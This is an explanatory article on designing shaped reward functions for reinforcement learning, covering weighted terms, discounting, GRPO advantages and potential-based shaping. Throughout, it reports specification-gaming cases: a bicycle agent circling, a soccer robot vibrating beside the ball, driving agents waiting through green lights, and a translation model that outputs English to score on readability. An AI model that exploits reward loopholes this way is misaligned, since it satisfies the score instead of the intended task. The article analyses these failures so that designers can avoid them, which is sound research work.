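# Conflicting terms in shaped reward functions: how weights trade off goals and create local optima

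## Rewards made of several weighted terms

A shaped reward function scores a machine-learning agent during training by adding up several terms, each multiplied by a number called its weight. Some terms measure the task itself, and others only guide learning. The terms can conflict. For example, a robot that gains points for speed and loses points for energy use may run or stand still, depending on the weights. Designers use such rewards for legged robots, driving, simulated tasks and language models, and the trained agent sometimes does only part of what its designer wanted.

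### Agent, policy and return

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability.

One example is a simulated walking robot that has to cross ten metres of floor to a marker. The state lists its joint angles, speed, tilt and distance from the marker. An action sets the motor torques for the next tenth of a second. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot arrives, falls over or runs out of time.

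Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. This gives the agent a mild incentive to reach the reward sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, regardless of how its behaviour looks to an observer.

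### The weighted sum

When the reward has K terms, its value at each step is

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

where each $r$ is a measurement and each $w$ a weight that the designer picks. mjlab's *Rewards*, a documentation page for a robot-training library, describes the same form, with negative weights for penalties. (Making the measurement negative and the weight positive comes to the same thing.)

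Suppose the walking robot has four terms. The first is its forward speed in metres per second. The second is 1 while the torso is upright and 0 otherwise. The third is minus the power that the motors draw, in watts. The fourth is 1 on the step when the robot arrives and 0 on every other step. If the robot walks upright at 1 m/s and draws 100 watts, it arrives after 100 steps with these totals:

| Term | Value on a step | Weight | Steps that count | Total |
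|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Upright posture | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Energy | −100 | 0.002 | 100 | −20 |
| Arrival | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The return without discounting is 230, and the arrival bonus makes up 43% of it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return drops to about 119 and the bonus to 37. The bonus's share falls to 31% because it comes last. So the discount factor also changes the balance between terms, even though it isn't listed as a weight.

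The arrival bonus is the task reward because it measures what the designer wants the robot to achieve. Speed and posture are shaping terms, since a robot that moves fast and stays upright will probably learn to arrive more easily. The energy term could be either, with the same formula in both cases. A designer who pays for batteries wants low consumption for its own sake, while another may add the term only because gentle movements are easier to learn.

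The performance measure is separate from all of these. It is the test the designer uses to judge the trained robot, such as the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the marker within twenty seconds. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) makes this distinction explicit. The agent trains on the shaped reward, and the designer scores the finished policy on a task objective, which can be much sparser because the agent does not learn from it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts earlier, with the objectives behind a task description. It derives measurable outcome variables as proxies for those objectives, and only then fits weights. On this account, a reward can be flawed before anyone chooses a weight, because its variables may measure the objectives poorly.

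Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a widely used simulated robot, shows that return can be a loose measure of performance. The stated goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. At each time step, the reward is 5 points if the robot stays up, plus 1.25 times its forward speed, minus 0.1 times the squared size of the action and a penalty for hard contacts. Over a full episode of 1,000 time steps, a robot that stands still gets nearly 5,000 points, and one that walks at 1 m/s gets about 6,250 before penalties. Standing still therefore earns about 80% of the walker's return, so anyone who looked only at the return would think the robot had mostly learned to walk.

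### How the policy changes

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, with some randomness in its choices. The algorithm adds up the rewards that followed each action, then shifts the network's parameters slightly to make actions followed by high returns more probable. The agent then collects a new batch with the changed policy. Each update starts from the current policy and moves it toward higher returns, so Murphy describes the result as a locally optimal policy.

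Raw returns are a noisy guide, because from a good position almost any action precedes a high return. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline and work with the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. $V(s)$ is the expected return if it follows the policy from $s$ onward. Suppose the robot is tilting forward in a state where $V(s)$ is 120. If a quick step has an expected return of 126, its advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is +6, and the update makes that step more probable. If freezing has an expected return of 111, its advantage is −9 and it becomes less probable. The algorithm computes these values from the weighted sum of the reward terms, so a gain of 10 on speed with a loss of 4 on energy produces the same +6 as a gain of 6 on posture alone.

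For language models the state is a prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, a word or piece of a word. Training a second network to estimate $V$ is expensive at that size. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, does without it. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often about eight, and the advantage of response $j$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

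$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_J)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_J)}$$

If two of eight responses are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether or not it affected the result.

### Why designers add dense terms

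Suppose the walking robot's only reward were the arrival bonus. An untrained policy applies roughly random torques, and the robot falls. If it reaches the marker once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 100 attempts has a 99% chance of containing no reward. Every return and every advantage is then zero, so the policy doesn't change, which is known as the sparse reward problem. A dense term such as speed gives reward on nearly every step, so some failed attempts score better than others and the algorithm can learn from the differences.

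*GHPO* (2025) explains that when all the rewards in a GRPO group are zero, the advantages are zero too, so the prompt contributes no gradient. If a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a prompt, a group of eight will have all-zero rewards about 17% of the time, rising to 92% at a success rate of 1%.

Groups with no reward are common in practice. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that 18.34% of groups had no reward, and addressed this with a weighted blend of a retrieval score and an expert rubric. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a 14-billion-parameter model was trained on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The run was stable after a series of fixes, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model gained no new ability to solve bugs.

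*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video-generating model on puzzles with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This reward was enough for mazes, which the model could already solve fairly often. It gave little useful signal on FlowFree and Sokoban, where the model's success rate started near zero, and partial credit for intermediate structure provided the missing signal.

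However, partial credit has to come from something other than eventual success. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four methods on a task that the base model never solved. Two of them scored each intermediate step by running the model onward from it to estimate how well it would do. All four methods learned nothing, and giving those two about five times as much training did not help. When every run fails, an estimate of progress based on those runs is zero. All the methods solved the task when the base model began with a success rate of about 20%.

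*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) found that raising a task's reward density, or how often the agent is rewarded, could lower the success rate. Potential-based shaping terms provably leave the optimal policies unchanged, but speed and posture bonuses like the robot's don't have that guarantee.

### Why equal weights do not mean equal influence

A weight multiplies a measurement, so it means little without the measurement's units. If the robot's designer recorded power in kilowatts instead of watts, the energy weight would have to rise from 0.002 to 2 to keep the reward the same.

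Real reward tables contain many such conversions. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs with weights that run from 8.0 for body height down to −0.00000025 for joint acceleration. The acceleration weight is tiny, but it multiplies a sum of squares. If twelve joints each change speed by 2 radians per second within a fiftieth of a second, the sum is 120,000 and the penalty is 0.03. That is still small beside the speed-tracking term, which can reach 2, but the difference is much smaller than the weights suggest. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) trained a humanoid robot with a weight of −200 for termination and 1.0 for tracking forward speed, but the termination penalty can apply only once in an episode, while the speed term counts on every step.

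How often a term counts also depends on the controller's rate. A survival bonus of 1 per step adds 50 points a second when the controller runs at 50 steps a second, and 200 when it runs at 200. To prevent this, mjlab by default multiplies every term by the duration of a step, which keeps the episode total the same at either rate for terms that accrue continuously. But a one-off penalty then shrinks as the rate rises. A weight of −200 on falling would subtract 4 points at 50 steps a second and only 1 point at 200.

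Even a term's total contribution is an unreliable measure of its influence on learning, because the policy changes in response to differences in reward between attempts. The humanoid's survival bonus is by far the largest term for a slow walker. But it adds the same 5,000 points to every policy that stays up for the full episode, so it doesn't affect which of those policies scores best.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, made this exact for GRPO. When the terms are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a term and the advantage is

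$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the term and $\sigma$ that of the total. (Correlations between terms add a further piece to the numerator.) In their toy case two terms have the same mean and the same weight, but standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The advantage is almost a copy of the second term. A weight multiplies a term's standard deviation, so the designer would have to weight the first term five times as heavily just to make the two count equally.

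Ichihara and colleagues also trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. In the training run they plotted, readability varied more from response to response than accuracy did. With a Llama model, plain GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One output was an English sentence, which contained no difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge model preferred the trained model to the original in only 35.6% of comparisons. That figure rose to 68.8% when the group divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the two together. Two other base models still improved under plain GRPO when translating into Japanese, though by less than with the correction.

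*CorrGRPO* (2026) traces a related effect to the denominator of the GRPO formula, which depends on the variance of each reward term and the covariance between terms. A large-scale term can dominate that denominator even when it is only weakly correlated with the others.

The difficulty of each objective also matters, and rescaling the rewards does not remove its effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. At equal weights, correctness could therefore change the total six times as much as format could. But they also found, more generally, that when one objective is much easier than the rest, a model often concentrates on it whatever the weights are.

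An agent trained on a weighted sum of reward terms can end up achieving only part of the goal for three reasons. The first is a wrong optimum, where the policy that scores highest under the sum is not the one that does the task best. The second is a local optimum, where no small change to the current policy raises its score, although a quite different policy would score higher on the same reward. The third is misassigned credit, where the learner reinforces or discourages actions that did not cause the reward.

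## When repeated partial rewards outscore the finished task

When a reward function has a wrong optimum, the behaviour that earns the highest total reward achieves only part of the goal. The learning algorithm correctly maximises that total, so more training or a better algorithm brings the agent closer to the unwanted behaviour. The usual cause is that the agent can collect a small reward many times but the reward for finishing only once, because finishing ends the episode.

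### The break-even weight

Suppose a simulated soccer robot starts beside the ball. Scoring takes 20 steps, pays 10 points and ends the episode. The designer also pays b points for touching the ball, and the robot can stay where it is and touch the ball on every second step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring any touches on the way to the goal, scoring is worth

$$10 \times 0.99^{20} = 8.18$$

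and touching the ball for ever is worth

$$b\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots) = \frac{b}{1 - 0.99^2} = 50.25\,b$$

If b is 0.2, the loop has a return of 10.05, so a robot that never scores gets a higher return than one that does, even though the reward for one touch is only a fiftieth of the reward for a goal. The two policies have equal returns when b is 8.18 / 50.25, or about 0.163.

Analyzing a single decision gives the same number. If the robot puts off scoring for one more touch, it gains b but delays the goal by two steps, which reduces the goal's discounted value by 8.18 × (1 − 0.99²) = 0.163. When b is larger than that, delaying gives a higher return. After the touch, the robot faces the same choice, so it delays again and never scores.

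The break-even value depends on how far away the goal is:

| Steps to the goal | Value of scoring | Break-even b |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.18 | 0.163 |
| 60 | 5.47 | 0.109 |
| 120 | 2.99 | 0.060 |
| 200 | 1.34 | 0.027 |

With b = 0.13 and the goal 20 steps away, a designer would see the robot score. With the goal 60 steps away, the same weight would make endless touching the best policy. Discounting reduces the value of the reward for scoring as the goal gets farther away, but the rewards for touching start immediately, so their total value stays the same.

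Changing the discount factor does not reliably help. At a discount factor of 0.999, the goal 20 steps away is worth 9.80, but the loop is worth 500b, so the break-even value of b drops to 0.02. Lowering the discount factor shortens the period over which the loop's rewards add up, but it also reduces the goal's value. The break-even value peaks at about 0.35, when the discount factor is near 0.95. If the reward per touch is higher than that, the loop outscores the goal at every discount factor.

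A time limit changes the optimum again. With 1,000 steps, no discounting and a robot that can observe the clock, the best policy at b = 0.2 is to touch the ball for 980 steps and then score.

Survival bonuses follow a slightly different rule because the agent also earns them on the way to the goal. By reaching the goal, it gives up all the bonuses that would have come afterwards. With a goal worth 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, the break-even bonus is 10 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.1 per step at any distance. Knox gives the general condition in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if all possible trajectories from a state have the same length. That condition fails in most tasks where a goal or a fall ends the episode.

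Discounting can make an agent avoid the goal even when there is no bonus to collect. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and the goal at the far end. The five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying at the start costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 and staying has infinite cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal costs 11.4 and staying costs 10, so the optimal policy is to stay. Raising the discount factor above about 0.92 makes reaching the goal cost less than staying, but it makes the ball-touching problem worse.

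### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward function rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

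If the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, each lap takes it about 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then 60 metres away again. If it earned one point for each metre of approach and lost none for moving away, it would gain 60 points per lap and end up where it started.

Klassen reduces the problem to a short chain of positions. The agent loses 1 point on every move, earns an extra 3 for moving toward the goal, and earns 100 for the final move into the goal, with no discounting. Going straight to the goal takes three forward moves worth 2 each and a final move worth 100, for a total of 106. Moving forward once and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1. After 107 round trips, the agent has more points than the direct route gives, and it can keep earning more.

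Some later accounts give a different cause. Parr (2024), in the lecture *Shaping*, describes a balancing bonus that adds up to more than the reward for arriving, so the agent circles if turning toward the goal risks a fall. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe small circles that earned reward for moving near the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm place the circles around the start and attribute them to rewarding progress without penalizing retreat. The difference affects how to fix the reward. Penalizing each metre of retreat would stop circling from earning a net reward for progress, but it would not remove the incentive to keep collecting a balancing bonus.

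The soccer case comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). As Forbes and colleagues retell it, a robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly. Parr explains, as in the calculation above, that many small rewards for touching the ball add up to more than the reward for scoring. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of this kind to shaping terms that are not potential-based, which means an agent can gain net reward by going round a loop.

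Exploration bonuses can cause the same problem. Some designers reward an agent for visiting places where it can't yet predict well what will happen next. The bonus normally stops once the agent has learned the place. Forbes and colleagues cite an experiment in which the agent became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images, because the images stayed unpredictable and the agent kept receiving the bonus.

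### Waiting at green lights and holding on to evidence

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a similar loop in simulated driving. They trained cars with the reward function from Roach, an earlier driving agent. One term in that function rewards matching a desired speed, and a car stopped at a red light earns it continuously. The simulator's lights often stayed red for a long time and green only briefly, so some policies learned to wait through the green light and collect the reward at the next red one.

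It is less clear that this was a wrong optimum. In many training runs, the car eventually stopped waiting, which suggests that driving on scored higher once the car could do it well. Until then, waiting was a safe choice because the car would probably have crashed. However, under the final policies, the car still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably to catch the next red.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced this reward with one based on the percentage of the route that the car completes. The new reward totals at most 100 points, however long the car takes, so the car cannot earn more by waiting.

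Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, compared a repeatable and a one-time payment for the same progress. Their agent is a vision-language model that inspects a series of images, stores what it finds and uses it to answer a question later. A checking program tracks which subgoals the agent has supported with valid evidence. The cumulative version of the reward pays the current level of progress at every step, while the incremental version pays only for changes in that level. If an episode has T steps and the agent achieves a subgoal at step t and keeps it, the two versions pay

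$$\text{cumulative: } \frac{w\,(T - t + 1)}{W} \qquad \text{incremental: } \frac{w}{W}$$

where w is the subgoal's weight and W is the sum of all the subgoals' weights. For one of ten equal subgoals, achieved at step 5 of 40, the cumulative version pays 3.6 and the incremental version 0.1. If answering ended the episode, an agent with nine of the ten subgoals and ten steps left would earn 9 points by waiting and 1 by finishing under the cumulative version.

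In the experiment, the agent trained on the incremental reward completed 25.8% of 500 test tasks, against 22.6% for the cumulative reward. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points. On 200 further tasks, the two agents completed 15.5% and 12.0%. An agent trained with no progress reward completed 23.8% of the first set and 12.5% of the second, so the cumulative reward appears not to have helped. But the agent trained on it still finished some tasks, even though repeated partial rewards can add up to more than the reward for finishing. One likely reason is that each agent started from a model already trained on examples, and the training discouraged it from moving far from that model.

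*What Broke & Why* warns that an agent rewarded for each web form field it fills can learn to fill fields over and over without submitting the form. It advises rewarding intermediate steps only when the agent reaches the real goal. This stops the loop, but failed attempts then receive no reward, which brings back the sparse reward problem that the intermediate rewards were meant to solve.

### Comparing trajectories to test a reward function

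A designer can check for a wrong optimum before training by calculating the returns of a few imagined trajectories. Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed tests of this kind in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) and applied them to published research on driving. They reviewed 19 publications, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and judged that 13 clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. The shaping terms rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles or steering straight. These are often good habits, but a driver sometimes has to break them, for example by changing lanes to get away from an erratic vehicle.

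Knox and colleagues studied ten of the publications in detail, eight of which used shaping. None of those eight separated the shaping terms from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping could change the optimal policy. One did report that its reward kept the racing cars in the centre of the track, which made them miss the best line.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many of the same terms as these earlier papers and warns that they can lead to behaviour such as following slow vehicles indefinitely. It calls this a local optimum, but also says that shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In that case, following indefinitely would be the optimum of the shaped reward, though not the intended behaviour.

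A designer can test a reward function by picking two trajectories whose ranking people would clearly agree on, adding up the reward along each, and checking that the better one has the higher return. In Knox's example, a drive earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for a crash, for a return of 3. A parked car gets 0, so the reward function ranks the drive with the crash above staying parked.

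Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of them gave the crash the higher return. Three of the nine show how the totals come about:

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
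| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Intersection crossing (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The reward published with the CARLA driving simulator gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. CIRL, a method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning, subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the car regains 100 points in less than a fifth of a second. The collision penalty would have to exceed 17,000 for the halfway crash to score below staying parked.

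The intersection reward passes this comparison, but a reward that ranks outcomes correctly can still favor very risky driving. In Knox's example, a crash scores −50, parking 0 and arriving 10. A car that arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car.

The indifference point measures this tolerance. It is the probability p of arriving at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

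$$G_{\text{park}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{park}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

For the intersection reward, p is (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or 0.835. Driving therefore scores higher than parking if the car crashes on fewer than 16.5% of its trips. At the indifference point, the car completes about 5.1 trips per crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. Knox and colleagues estimated the length of a trip at 20 metres, which gives 0.11 km of driving per crash. A designer can compare that with the distance human drivers travel per crash, or with the distance the people affected would accept.

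None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest, from a system called LeTS-Drive, had an indifference point of 1.02 km per crash. (The appendix lists its crash return as −516, but the formula gives about −2,342, which matches the published indifference point.) Knox and colleagues calculated that a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk teenagers and still meet this standard.

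The estimates are rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and trip lengths for several papers, and they got the drunk-driving figure by multiplying an ordinary crash rate by 37. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. The estimates also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training and which would usually make a late crash count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a penalty of 100 that arrives after 30 seconds is worth about 5 at the start.

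All nine reward functions gave the highest return to arriving safely, so the optimal policy for a car that could always arrive safely would be to do so. The wrong ranking matters when a safe arrival is not certain. Under the CARLA reward, a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns a higher return than staying parked, so the optimal policy would set out even in a storm that no policy could drive through safely.

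A progress term can also overvalue partial trips when there is no crash. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before starting. If the reward is the fraction of the route covered, both average 0.5, although most passengers would prefer the taxi that cancels.

One method for finding loopholes in a reward function starts with a recorded trajectory in which a trained agent shows the unwanted behaviour. The designer changes the trajectory just enough to remove that behaviour and calculates the return of both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward is probably encouraging the behaviour. For a bicycle agent that rides in circles, the designer would compare its recorded path with one that leaves the circle and heads for the goal.

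### The cost of a larger penalty

A larger goal reward or crash penalty would have fixed the problem in any single calculation, but the goal reward needed grows with the length of the task. If touching the ball earns 0.2, scoring from 20 steps away is the soccer robot's best policy when the goal reward exceeds 12.3. That threshold rises to 18.4 from 60 steps away and 75 from 200 steps away, so the designer has to know the longest task in advance.

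The designer could instead lower the shaping weight until the unwanted behaviour disappears. Forbes and colleagues note that this can also remove much of the shaping term's benefit for learning, and that it generally does not guarantee the optimal policies stay the same.

The numbers for driving are much larger. Suppose the designer of the intersection reward wanted driving to score higher than parking only if the car crashed less than once in 2,000 km, roughly the estimate for the drunk teenager. At 20 metres per trip, that is one crash in about 100,000 trips. Arriving scores 1.8 points more than parking, so the crash penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. A beginner that crashed on half its trips would then average about −90,000 per trip, compared with −1 for staying parked.

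Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the car can learn from such a penalty, correctly, that it does not yet drive well enough, and may then stop moving and never improve. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or beginning with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Keeping the penalty small permanently is a poor substitute, because the penalty needed to deter crashes without discouraging driving generally grows with the car's skill.

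Very large penalties can also fail when the training code clips rewards, meaning it limits each one to a fixed range. Knox lists clipping as a hazard, with the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the range is −1 to 1, the penalty becomes −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

Jaeger and colleagues deliberately subtract only 1 point for a collision, because a larger penalty could, early in training, punish the car for starting to drive. Most of the reward lost in a crash is lost because the episode ends and the car can't earn the rest of its 100 points. Their cars scored 64 on a simulated driving benchmark, 42 points more than Roach. But a car that completes half the route without other infractions and then crashes still gets 49 points, while a parked car gets 0. This reward therefore scores the crash above staying parked, failing the same comparison as seven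 of the nine earlier rewards.

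## Shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged

A shaping term can create a wrong optimum when the agent earns reward for progress and keeps it after undoing the progress, as the circling bicycle and the vibrating soccer robot did. Ng, Harada and Russell solved this by restricting the form of the term instead of its weight. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher in states that look closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

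$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. The agent gains reward when the potential rises and pays it back when the potential falls. Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this term is also optimal without it, and vice versa. This holds for any potential, including a badly chosen one.

A designer can base the potential on a rough estimate of the remaining work. In one test problem that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid and loses 1 point per step, and each move succeeds with a probability of 0.8. The potential is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, so a state 16 squares away has a potential of −20. In a harder version, the agent must pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If the designer estimates 40 steps for the task, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8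 with each flag.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose an episode has three moves and passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result for an episode of N moves:

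$$G_{\text{shaped}} = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the shaping rewards total −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected return from s₀ shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that never ends, γ^N shrinks toward zero as N grows, so the same result holds for any bounded potential.

A loop between two states shows the effect. State A has a potential of 2 and state B has a potential of 5. Without discounting, the agent gains 3 points by moving from A to B and loses 3 by moving back, so a full loop earns nothing. According to Parr, the intuition behind the theorem is that the shaping rewards around any cycle must add up to zero.

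With a discount factor of 0.9, moving to B earns 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. Moving back earns 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2, or −2.88 when discounted to the start of the lap. Each lap loses 0.38 points, so an agent that circles forever loses 0.38 / (1 − 0.81) = 2 points in total, the same as an agent that leaves A immediately.

If the designer lowers the potentials of A and B by 4, to −2 and 1, each lap earns 0.38 points, a positive reward as in the old loophole. The agent still has no reason to prefer the loop, because circling forever earns 2 points in total and leaving immediately also earns 2.

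Klassen's slides prove the theorem through the values of actions instead of whole episodes. For any policy, shaping changes the value of action a in state s to

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action remains the best. The same subtraction applies under every policy, so a policy that falls 5 points short of the optimum still falls exactly 5 points short after shaping. The advantage of each action, Q − V, doesn't change either, because Φ(s) is subtracted from both Q and V and cancels.

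### The potential of the final state

Forgetting to set the final potential to zero can reverse the agent's choice. In Grześ's example, an agent can end the episode in one of two states. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0, so the shaped returns are

$$\text{first: } 1000\gamma \qquad \text{second: } 100 + 10\gamma$$

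The worthless ending scores higher than the better one whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. At γ = 0.99, the worthless ending scores 990 and the better one 109.9.

Setting the final potential to zero works because the shaping reward on the last move then cancels whatever potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last move, but that doesn't work because the total then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state, which can also differ between routes.

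The rule applies wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. A state where one episode stops can keep its normal potential in episodes that continue past it. In a long discounted task, the error from ignoring the rule may be negligible, because a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the final potential by about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps.

### Other forms of shaping

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping term without this form makes a worse policy optimal in some environment. The same term may do no harm in others. A small bonus for touching the ball, for example, misled the soccer robot only when it started far from the goal.

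A designer who knows the environment well may therefore be able to use terms other than potential-based shaping safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. This set depends on the task's dynamics, meaning how actions lead to new states, which designers of robots and driving agents rarely know exactly. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential-based shaping remains the only safe term to add even when the guarantee must cover a much smaller set of possible dynamics.

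### Shaping as a different starting point

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what the shaping rewards do to a learner that stores its value estimates in a table. Q-learning, the algorithm in his proof, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action. After each move, it shifts the estimate toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

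$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift.

Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives the shaping rewards and starts with the estimates Q₀(s,a). The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, they make identical updates.

For example, suppose that γ is 0.9, α is 0.5 and Q₀ is zero everywhere. Both learners move from a state with a potential of 2 to one with a potential of 5 and get no task reward. The first learner receives a shaping reward of 2.5, so its term in brackets is 2.5. The second learner's term is 0.9 × 5 − 2, which is also 2.5. Both estimates rise by 1.25, to 1.25 and 3.25, so they still differ by 2, the potential of the first state. By induction, the difference stays the same after every later update.

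The two learners also behave the same if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, as almost all standard methods do. Potential-based shaping thus acts like a change to a tabular learner's initial estimates, which experience corrects where they are wrong.

A good first guess can save a lot of work. If the potential equals the true optimal value of each state, the best action has an expected shaped reward of

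$$E[r + \gamma V^*(s')] - V^*(s) = 0$$

and every worse action has a negative one. The agent could then find the best action from the immediate reward alone. But a bad first guess can be very expensive. Wiewiora points to earlier results on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. When the starting estimates are too low, finding the goal for the first time may take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic estimates and predictable moves, the growth is only polynomial.

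### Several objectives at once

The same cancellation works when a task has several objectives and the designer keeps their scores separate. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) gives each objective its own potential. Shaping then shifts every policy's score on objective c by −Φ_c(s₀), so a policy that beats another on speed and loses on cost still does so by the same margins. The set of Pareto-optimal policies therefore stays the same, since a policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

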